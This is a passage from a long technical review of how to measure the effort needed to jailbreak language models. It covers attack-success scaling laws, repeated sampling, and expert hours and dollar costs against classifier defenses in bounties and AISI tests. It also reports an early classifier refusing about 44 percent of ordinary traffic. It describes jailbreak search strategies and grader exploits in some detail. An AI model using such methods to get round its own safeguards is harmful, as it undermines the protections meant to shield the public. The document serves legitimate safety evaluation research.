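In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether a power law is the right description at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that strong attacks can change the form of the curve. Without added attack text, or with a weak attack, the failure rate follows a power law. With a strong attack it follows

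$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

The exponential factor eventually dominates, and the remaining failures then disappear much faster. The proposed explanation is that a weak attack leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, whereas a strong one raises $p$ above some minimum even for the safest request, and this minimum determines $\mu$. Attacks on Llama 3.2 3B showed a clear departure from the power law, but attacks on a stronger GPT model did not.

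Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both parts of that curve. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution would. The exponent then rises slowly with $N$. Biroli measured an increase from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A rising exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low, since a line fitted to early attempts misses the later acceleration.

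Biroli attributes the exponential part to the limited number of test requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attack has broken all the others, only that one contributes to the failure rate. The chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially with further attempts. To check this explanation, Biroli took random subsets of a 400-request collection. The exponential decline began later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the list causes it.

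That is good evidence about Biroli's attack, which mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the optimized attack text that Halder and colleagues used. If their explanation is right, the exponential decline should begin at about the same $N$ however many requests a tester adds. Repeating Biroli's subset test with Halder and colleagues' attacks would check this.

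Biroli's curve made better forecasts than the Beta distribution on the two models where it was tested to 10,000 attempts. Biroli fitted it to 100 random variations of each request, with 300 replies sampled for each. For larger numbers of variations, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. The judge used for the main results was unreliable, and a human check found that only 14 percent of the replies it flagged were harmful. But the advantage remained with a stricter judge whose flags were right 79 percent of the time. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so the curve for the largest models is still unknown. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses a different curve, a saturating exponential, to describe how success grows with the attacker's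 compute.

For a developer, the practical difference is in the last few percent of requests. A pure power law suggests that an attacker will need a very large number of attempts to succeed on them. Both 2026 accounts suggest that, at least for smaller models, a persistent attacker can succeed with fewer.

### Attempts that aren't really different

All of these formulas assume that each attempt is a new draw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that some of their attempts were not. One of their attacks always sent the same prompt for a given request, and they had set the target model to choose its most likely words instead of sampling at random. The attack's hundred attempts were therefore one attempt repeated a hundred times, with tiny differences caused by the way the server grouped its calculations, and the problem wasn't visible in any individual reply.

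They switched on random sampling and reran everything. As a check, they also recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their corrected tests. A low ratio doesn't always mean there is an error, because a filter may block every attempt with the same message.

The source of the randomness affects how well a defense withstands repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared a filter run by a separate classifier with a defense that asks the target model to judge the request and answer it in a single reply. The self-judging model samples its verdict at random along with its answer, so the attacker gets a new verdict on every attempt. In 10,000 attempts against each defense on Gemma 2 9B, the self-judging defense stopped 99.8 percent and let through roughly 20, while the classifier stopped 95.6 percent and let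 through roughly 440. Yet within 100 attempts per request, the attacker broke 12 of 100 requests under the self-judging defense and 10 under the classifier, because the classifier's failures were concentrated on a few requests and the self-judging defense's were spread thinly.

Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step that always gives the same result for the same request. They didn't measure how much this would add to the defender's costs or how many harmless requests it would block.

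### Rare failures among millions of queries

A developer about to release a model has a related problem. The model will receive a huge number of different queries, rather than one attacker's repeated request, and a test can include only a tiny sample of them. The queries that are easiest to exploit matter most here, whereas the hardest requests determine how a benchmark's ASR grows at high $N$.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin by estimating each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. This gives useful information even if no reply in the test was harmful. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, they argue that for large $n$

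$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}$$

with $c$ and $k$ estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in base 10. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives a chance of about one in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

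One test of this method used 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions to make the substance. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries predicted the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but a few very large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

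Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but much lower than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

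Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found this kind of accumulated risk in their own data.

The forecasts cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. They also assume that queries after release resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. They are therefore better suited to estimating accidental or casual misuse than what a determined attacker could achieve.

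### Success within k attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates for repeated attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt-injection results by number of attempts, type of task and whether extra safeguards were on. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without the safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

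If every test case had been equally hard, a 17.8 percent chance per attempt would have produced a 98 percent success rate within 20 attempts. Success rose much more slowly, which suggests that the cases varied widely in difficulty, as with jailbreaks. A power law drawn through the two results without safeguards reaches 57.1 percent success after 13 to 21 attempts, depending on whether it is fitted to the failure rate or to $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$. With safeguards the attacker needed 200 attempts, so the safeguards multiplied the number of attempts by roughly 10 to 15. They look much weaker when judged by the drop in success rate from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

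VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. For a single test case, 200 independent failures make it unlikely that $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is above about 1.5 percent, but an attacker with thousands of attempts could still succeed at a lower $p$.

Later models appear to resist prompt injection better. In a card dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt-injection tests.

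## How many hours do experts need to break a deployed model?

Counting attempts works well for attacks that a program can repeat thousands of times, but researchers usually measure skilled people's attacks in hours. Published times range from ten minutes to 100 hours, but the attackers had different tasks and help, and some figures leave out time spent on failed searches.

### Timing people before and after adversarial training

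*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is one of the earliest and best-designed timing studies. It tested a program that received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add another without injuring any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a second model, a classifier trained to recognize injuries, blocked the ones it scored as unsafe. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages that contained an injury but that it would let through.

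The researchers then trained the classifier on the contractors' successful passages, automatic paraphrases of them, and passages contractors had written with an editing tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the adversarially trained one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. The 95 percent confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap in either case. But the tool offset most of the gain from training, since contractors using it against the trained classifier needed on average only 6 minutes more than contractors without it needed against the original.

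In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to one of four classifiers each day, without revealing which, so that differences in skill would average out. They divided the total time spent attacking each classifier, including time spent on failures, by the number of successes. The effort figures also showed differences between the classifiers that an ordinary test would have missed. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and every classifier missed two or three of them, with or without adversarial training.

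The Redwood team later judged its first public account of the project too positive. One researcher using the tool had needed only about 40 minutes to get a blatantly violent passage past the trained classifier. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, such as an indirect hint that someone had died, so the classifier's training data contained few blatant ones. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the doubled times overstate how much harder the classifier became to fool with other kinds of attack.

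### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense for Anthropic's Claude models that uses classifiers to screen both users' requests and the model's replies. Developers write a "constitution" listing allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. The test was a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

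About 183 people actively participated. From usage logs and surveys, Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that this estimate may be too high because it relies on participants' own reports.

To win the top prize, a participant had to find a universal jailbreak that drew answers to all ten questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded, but nine reached that level of detail on more than six questions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this goal because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because someone without scientific training would need reliable help with nearly every step of making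 a weapon. That is reasonable for a novice, but a trained chemist might need only one or two answers.

The number of successful reports per question ranged from four on the hardest to more than 30 on the easiest. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let users see up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the classifiers, though a real attacker could have used it.

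The biggest problem with the result is that the system refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for any company's product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent. It blocked more than 95 percent of a large set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, but people had spent the thousands of hours attacking the earlier prototype.

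A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a different result. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of the four used a clearly universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case. Anthropic offered cash prizes only from the third day, so the time to the first success partly reflects participants' motivation.

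Finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is statistically compatible with finding one in 3,700. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 28 percent of 4,720-hour campaigns.

### A cheaper defense that resisted better

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested the 2025 design again, this time in a version that refused only 0.073 percent of customers' queries. Bounty hunters found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates.

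The researchers then built three successors. The first, an "exchange classifier", checks each reply together with its request, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. The second adds a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious tenth to the exchange classifier. In the third, the production version, the first screening is done by a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation.

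In the table, a high-risk break is a jailbreak that answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The compute figures cover only the classifiers and are scaled so that the 2025 design equals 100.

| Defense | Attack queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Computing cost | Customer queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
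| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

From the first row of the table to the last, the compute needed to run the classifiers fell about 29-fold, while breaks per query fell nearly fourfold. A better design can therefore reduce the compute a defender uses while increasing the effort an attacker needs. The table leaves out what Anthropic spent on research and testing to develop the better design.

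The fourfold improvement is uncertain because the last row contains only one break. If the production version were as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaks on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The data can't reliably separate the three newer systems from each other. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

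The discovery times are even less informative. The only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. High-risk breaks took an average of 33 hours to find on the two-stage system, and the only one on the production version took 30. By these times alone, the production version looks about as easy to break as the 2025 design.

These times cover only the searches that succeeded. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version and found one high-risk break. Dividing the total time by the number of breaks, the method Ziegler and colleagues used, therefore gives 1,736 hours per high-risk break instead of 30. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to report breaks per thousand queries because some systems received far more attacks than others. This measure is fairer than comparing the times of successful searches, but it gives a beginner's query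 the same weight as an expert's.

Some attackers are also more capable than the bounty hunters. Experts outside the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools, while no bounty hunter found one. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced in February 2026 that it had an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A bounty can therefore overstate Schechter's cost to break if the people who could break the system most cheaply don't take part.

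### The UK institute's expert times

AISI's own experts have reported much shorter times than the bounty hunters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it says the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

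In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies said the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company can therefore advertise a model as well defended even though users can post embarrassing outputs from it the same day. The time needed to find a jailbreak also varied among recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

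Models with open weights are the hardest to defend. Anyone can easily remove their refusal training and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Some closed models take longer to break, which AISI attributes mostly to the work companies put into defenses and only slightly to the models' greater capability.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI had changed by the time of release. We also can't use it to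 tell whether defenses had weakened since the seven-hour result, because that result concerned biology.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI did more safeguard testing than for any earlier release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. According to the security vendor Penligent, the card states that AISI still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

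OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that measures attacker effort in attempts. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model passes at a budget of $n$ only if it withstands all $n$ attacks. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models. The test left out the classifiers that guard the released product, so the product would be harder to break than the model tested. In a separate test of prompt injections, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The attacks' success rate therefore fell about 18-fold, and an attacker would need about 18 times as many attempts if each attempt were independent.

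The red-team study of Claude Fable 5 described earlier also counted search steps. Converting attempts or steps into expert hours requires knowing how long the attack took to design.

### What one time per model can show

AISI gives a single time for each of the two models in its 40-fold comparison. Suppose that an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any given hour of work, however long they have already spent. If the average time is $m$, the chance of still having found nothing after $t$ hours is

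$$\Pr(T>t)=e^{-t/m}$$

After one success at time $t$, the 95 percent confidence interval for $m$ runs from $t/3.69$ to $t/0.025$. A success after seven hours is therefore compatible with an average from about two hours to nearly 280 hours.

If searches succeed at a steady rate and two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search takes at least $k$ times as long as the first is $1/(1+k)$. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which gives a chance of 2.3 percent, so luck alone is fairly unlikely to explain AISI's result. But the 95 percent interval for the true ratio runs from 1.1 to about 1,600, so the "40" is a very rough estimate. Real searches don't succeed at a perfectly steady rate, and the interval would be narrower if their times varied less than a steady rate implies.

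The two times also measure different things. The expert broke the first model using a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes cover finding and applying it but not the work of discovering it. The seven hours on the second model include inventing a new attack. If somebody published that attack and the developer didn't defend against it, the next expert might also need only 10 minutes. A fairer comparison would report the time to apply known attacks and the time to invent a new one separately for both models.

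Attackers' experience biases comparisons in the other direction. AISI's team has attacked one model after another, and Davies says it develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve. A model that takes a practiced team seven hours to break might have taken the same people several days a year earlier, so a flat trend in hours could hide real progress by defenders. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

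Testers also have an easier task than real attackers. In the 2025 bounty, Sharma and colleagues explained how the defense was built and told participants which of their answers had passed. The public demonstration had an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, but in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses as it found them. AISI also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

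An hour count also doesn't measure the quality of the answers the attacker gets, so two jailbreaks that each took 30 hours to find can differ greatly in value. When Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the 2025 classifiers, its score fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32.3 percent with the other.

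### Hours as event times

Testers could learn much more by giving the same model to several independent teams and recording how long each takes to break it, which is the event time $T$ of the risk curve. Suppose six teams each have up to 40 hours. Four find a universal jailbreak, after 6, 11, 19 and 34 hours. The fifth has to leave after 15 hours without finding one, and the sixth is still searching at 40 hours.

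The four successful searches took an average of 17.5 hours, but the six teams worked 125 hours in total, or about 31 hours per success. The Kaplan–Meier method gives a 33 percent chance of a break within 11 hours, 56 percent within 19 and 78 percent within 34. If success comes at a steady rate, the 95 percent interval for the average time is about 12 to 115 hours. That is still wide, but the upper end is nine times the lower, compared with almost 150 times for an interval based on a single success.

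To compare two models, each team should attack both, with half of the teams starting on each, so that skill and practice affect both models equally. Even then, testers would need about 16 successes per model to statistically distinguish a measured twofold difference from no difference. Ziegler and colleagues could measure a doubling because contractors produced more than 1,300 successful passages in the final attack. Getting 32 successes across two models would be expensive when experts need days to find a universal jailbreak. Developers may have to pay for them if they want to cite such times in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

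Anthropic's bounties may already have produced much of the necessary data. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attempts against the production version. If the success rate is constant, this implies with 95 percent confidence that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. However, that calculation treats 100 people working one hour each as equivalent to one person working 100 hours. Active participants in the 2025 bounty spent about 26 hours each on average, and participants in the public demonstration spent about 11. Both averages are below the 27 to 100 hours that later bounty hunters reported for their successful searches, so many participants may have given up before they had a realistic chance. A risk curve based on each participant's hours would show how much the chance of success rises for those who keep going.

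## How much money does it take to find a jailbreak?

A program that searches for jailbreaks replaces most of an expert's hours with fees to the company that runs the target model, so the cost is easy to state in dollars. In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI compared four leading models by this cost in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It put the average cost of a universal jailbreak at about $58 for one model and $278 for another, and found none for the other two.

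### Testing 1,500 candidates

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote a program that can combine them into more than 100 million complete attacks. The program drew 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) picked another 500.

The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each domain asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. Running every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers filtered the candidates in three stages, separately for each domain. A candidate first had to succeed on at least half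 of 8 requests, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. Candidates that passed both stages were run on all 72, and those that succeeded on at least 75 percent counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 (6 percent) were universal in at least one domain against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were universal against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert red-teamer's 500 candidates, which drew on the same techniques, 385 (77 percent) were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. No candidate from either group was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

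Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7 percent chance of succeeding on Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 percent chance on GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. These rates don't show what a universal jailbreak would cost, since an attack that works on one request may fail on most others.

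### The cost of finding one jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the total cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the search cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first.

The researchers imagine an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks in random order, testing each on 8 requests. If fewer than 4 attempts succeed, the attacker moves on to the next candidate. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 attempts, and ends the search if at least 75 percent of them succeed. They chose 103 because, by conventional statistical standards, it is the smallest sample that can distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time.

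The expected cost is the product of three factors:

$$\text{cost}=\underbrace{\bar c}_{\text{price per attempt}}\times\underbrace{\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\,D}_{\text{candidates tried}}\times\underbrace{\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]}_{\text{attempts per candidate}}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average fee per attempt, $n$ is the number of candidates in the pool, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. If these chances add up to 10 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker tries about 100 candidates before one passes. $D$ is a penalty that raises the cost when successful candidates are similar, and $\bar s$ is the share of candidates that pass the first 8 attempts.

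Finding a chemical weapons jailbreak on Grok 4.5 costs an estimated $102 for this attacker and $719 for one who skips the screening and makes 103 attempts with every candidate. The other factors are nearly the same for both, so screening must reduce the average to about 14.6 attempts per candidate, which implies that about 7 percent of candidates pass the screen.

Timm and colleagues don't publish the price per attempt for this case, but the $3,650 they spent on Grok covered at least 40,000 attempts, so each cost at most about nine cents. If the price was seven cents, the attacker would try about 100 candidates:

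$$\$0.07\times 100\times 14.6\approx\$102$$

The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak in each domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening first | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
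| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening lowers the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11, and a small amount is enough. With one trial attempt per candidate, the median cost across Grok's five domains falls from $925 to $129.

### Near-duplicates and averages

To calculate the penalty $D$, the researchers compare the techniques in each pair of jailbreaks, leaving aside any that every candidate uses. They divide the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either. For $m$ equally reliable jailbreaks with an average overlap of $r$, the penalty works out as

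$$D=1+(m-1)r$$

$D$ is 1 for ten jailbreaks with nothing in common and 10 for ten identical ones, which therefore count as a single jailbreak. An average overlap of 20 percent gives a $D$ of 2.8, which nearly triples the estimated cost.

Similarity among working jailbreaks doesn't change how long a random search through the pool takes. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker will try about 100 before finding one, whether or not the ten are alike. Timm and colleagues penalize similarity because they reason that ten versions of one idea amount to one weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate weaknesses. The penalty is more useful for judging what would happen after the developer blocks one jailbreak, since the same fix would probably stop its near-copies.

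The average cost per jailbreak can be much lower than the estimated cost of finding one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says an attacker could reach Grok's weakest domain for $24. That is the average cost per jailbreak for cyberattacks, where the estimated cost of finding one is $206. In a simple random search, the two figures would be equal, because the first success costs as much on average as each later one. The $206 estimate is higher because its calculation penalizes near-duplicates and gives only partial credit to jailbreaks close to the 75 percent bar.

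The announcement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok across every domain, which is an overstatement. The $58 is an average over jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and none was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

### When the search finds nothing

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the cost is censored, and Timm and colleagues report it as more than $14,200 in every domain. They get this bound from the rule of three, a standard way to interpret a run of failures. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible candidates is universal. The chance that $n$ random candidates include none of them is

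$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

The chance of $n$ failures in a row falls to 5 percent when $np=-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. After $n$ failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that $p$, the share of candidates that work, is below $3/n$, and that an attacker would need at least $n/3$ tries on average. For 1,000 failures, that means at most 0.3 percent of candidates work and the average search takes at least 333 tries. With more than 100 million combinations, 0.3 percent would still be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

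Dividing $14,200 across 333 candidates with 103 attempts each gives 41 cents per attempt. That is a plausible price for Fable 5, which, according to *Behold Mythos!*, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, 41 cents would pay for about 5,000 input tokens and 7,200 output tokens.

However, Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for an attacker who screens first. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, as seems likely with Fable 5, that attacker makes about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, and the lower bound drops to about $1,100. They also give $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5, where attempts were much cheaper. The figure makes sense as a lower bound for someone who fully tests every candidate at Fable 5's prices. For an attacker who screens, the results show only that Fable 5 costs at least ten times as much to break as Grok's cheapest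 domain, which is not enough to support FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold difference.

The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. An attacker whose expected cost is $14,200 has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding for $1,500 or less.

Mistakes by the automated judge make the absence of jailbreaks harder to interpret. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand, the judge had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76 percent, barely above the bar. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67 percent and fail. The miss rate can't be the same for every jailbreak, because the red-teamer's candidates included ten universal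 biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. But the empty biology row in the table is still weak evidence that Grok and Gemini are safe in biology.

The evidence for the two strongest models is better. The staff checked 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same companies, and found no real successes. But that means they couldn't measure how often the judge misses successes on those companies' models.

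### What the attacker already has

The dollar figures cover only the fees for using the model. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their toolkit, including the 67 techniques, the test requests and the judge, and they don't count the cost of anyone's time. An hour of a skilled programmer's work could cost more than the $58 in fees. The red-teamer's choices worked so often against Grok that a similar expert would spend very little on fees, and nearly all the cost would be labor.

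The researchers also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak found outside this study did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

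### Bounties as prices

A bounty hunter supplies the tools and the labor, so the reward that brings in a working jailbreak is closer to a market price, the measure Schechter proposed for ordinary software. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same two prizes. By April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions instead of ten. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the program permanent. Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

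An unclaimed offer supports only Schechter's less reliable lower limit on the cost, and that limit is even weaker if only the first success earns the full prize. A hunter with a 10 percent chance of winning $25,000 would earn $2,500 on average, which pays for 25 hours of work at $100 an hour. The successful searches in Anthropic's later bounties took between 27 and 100 hours, so many capable people could reasonably decide not to take part.

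The hours people spent are more informative. SecurityWeek reports that outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If success comes at a steady rate, the rule of three implies that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average, or $33,000 of labor at $100 an hour. Unlike FAR.AI's program, the bounty hunters could adapt their attacks to the model's replies.

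A bounty for universal jailbreaks doesn't measure the cost of narrower ones, which seem to be much cheaper. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty company 0DIN worked against Fable 5 on its first day. The count had been 91 for Claude Opus 4.8, on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks either, and 130 for Opus 4.7.

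Developers and contest organizers also compete for the same skilled people. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to that amount for exceptional critical findings in its general bug bounty. This is more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a total of $300,000 in prize money across the contest for jailbreaking leading companies' models. Someone who has a universal jailbreak could also use it or sell it to a criminal, so a bounty that is too low may go unclaimed even if somebody has already found one.

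## Does scaling a language model and its adversarial training outpace the attacker?

The effort needed for a jailbreak is measured on one model at one time. To find out whether developers can keep raising it, researchers have to vary the compute developers use and measure how much the attacker's effort changes. The largest public study to do this with language models found that, for a model of any given size, the compute needed for an attack rose more slowly than the compute used for adversarial training, so attackers were gaining. But adversarial training worked better on larger models, which makes the long-run outcome less clear.

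### The offense-defense slope

Fix a success rate, such as 2 percent. Let $D$ be the compute a developer spends on defense, and $A$ the attack compute per input needed to reach that success rate. On a plot of $A$ against $D$ with logarithmic axes, the offense-defense slope is

$$s=\frac{d\log A}{d\log D}$$

The slope is the percentage rise in $A$ when $D$ rises by 1 percent. If the slope is constant, then $A=kD^s$, where $s$ is the slope and $k$ is a constant. At a slope of 0.5, multiplying the defender's $D$ by 100 multiplies the attacker's $A$ by only $100^{0.5}=10$. The same increase in $D$ multiplies $A$ by 100 at a slope of 1 and by 1,000 at a slope of 1.5.

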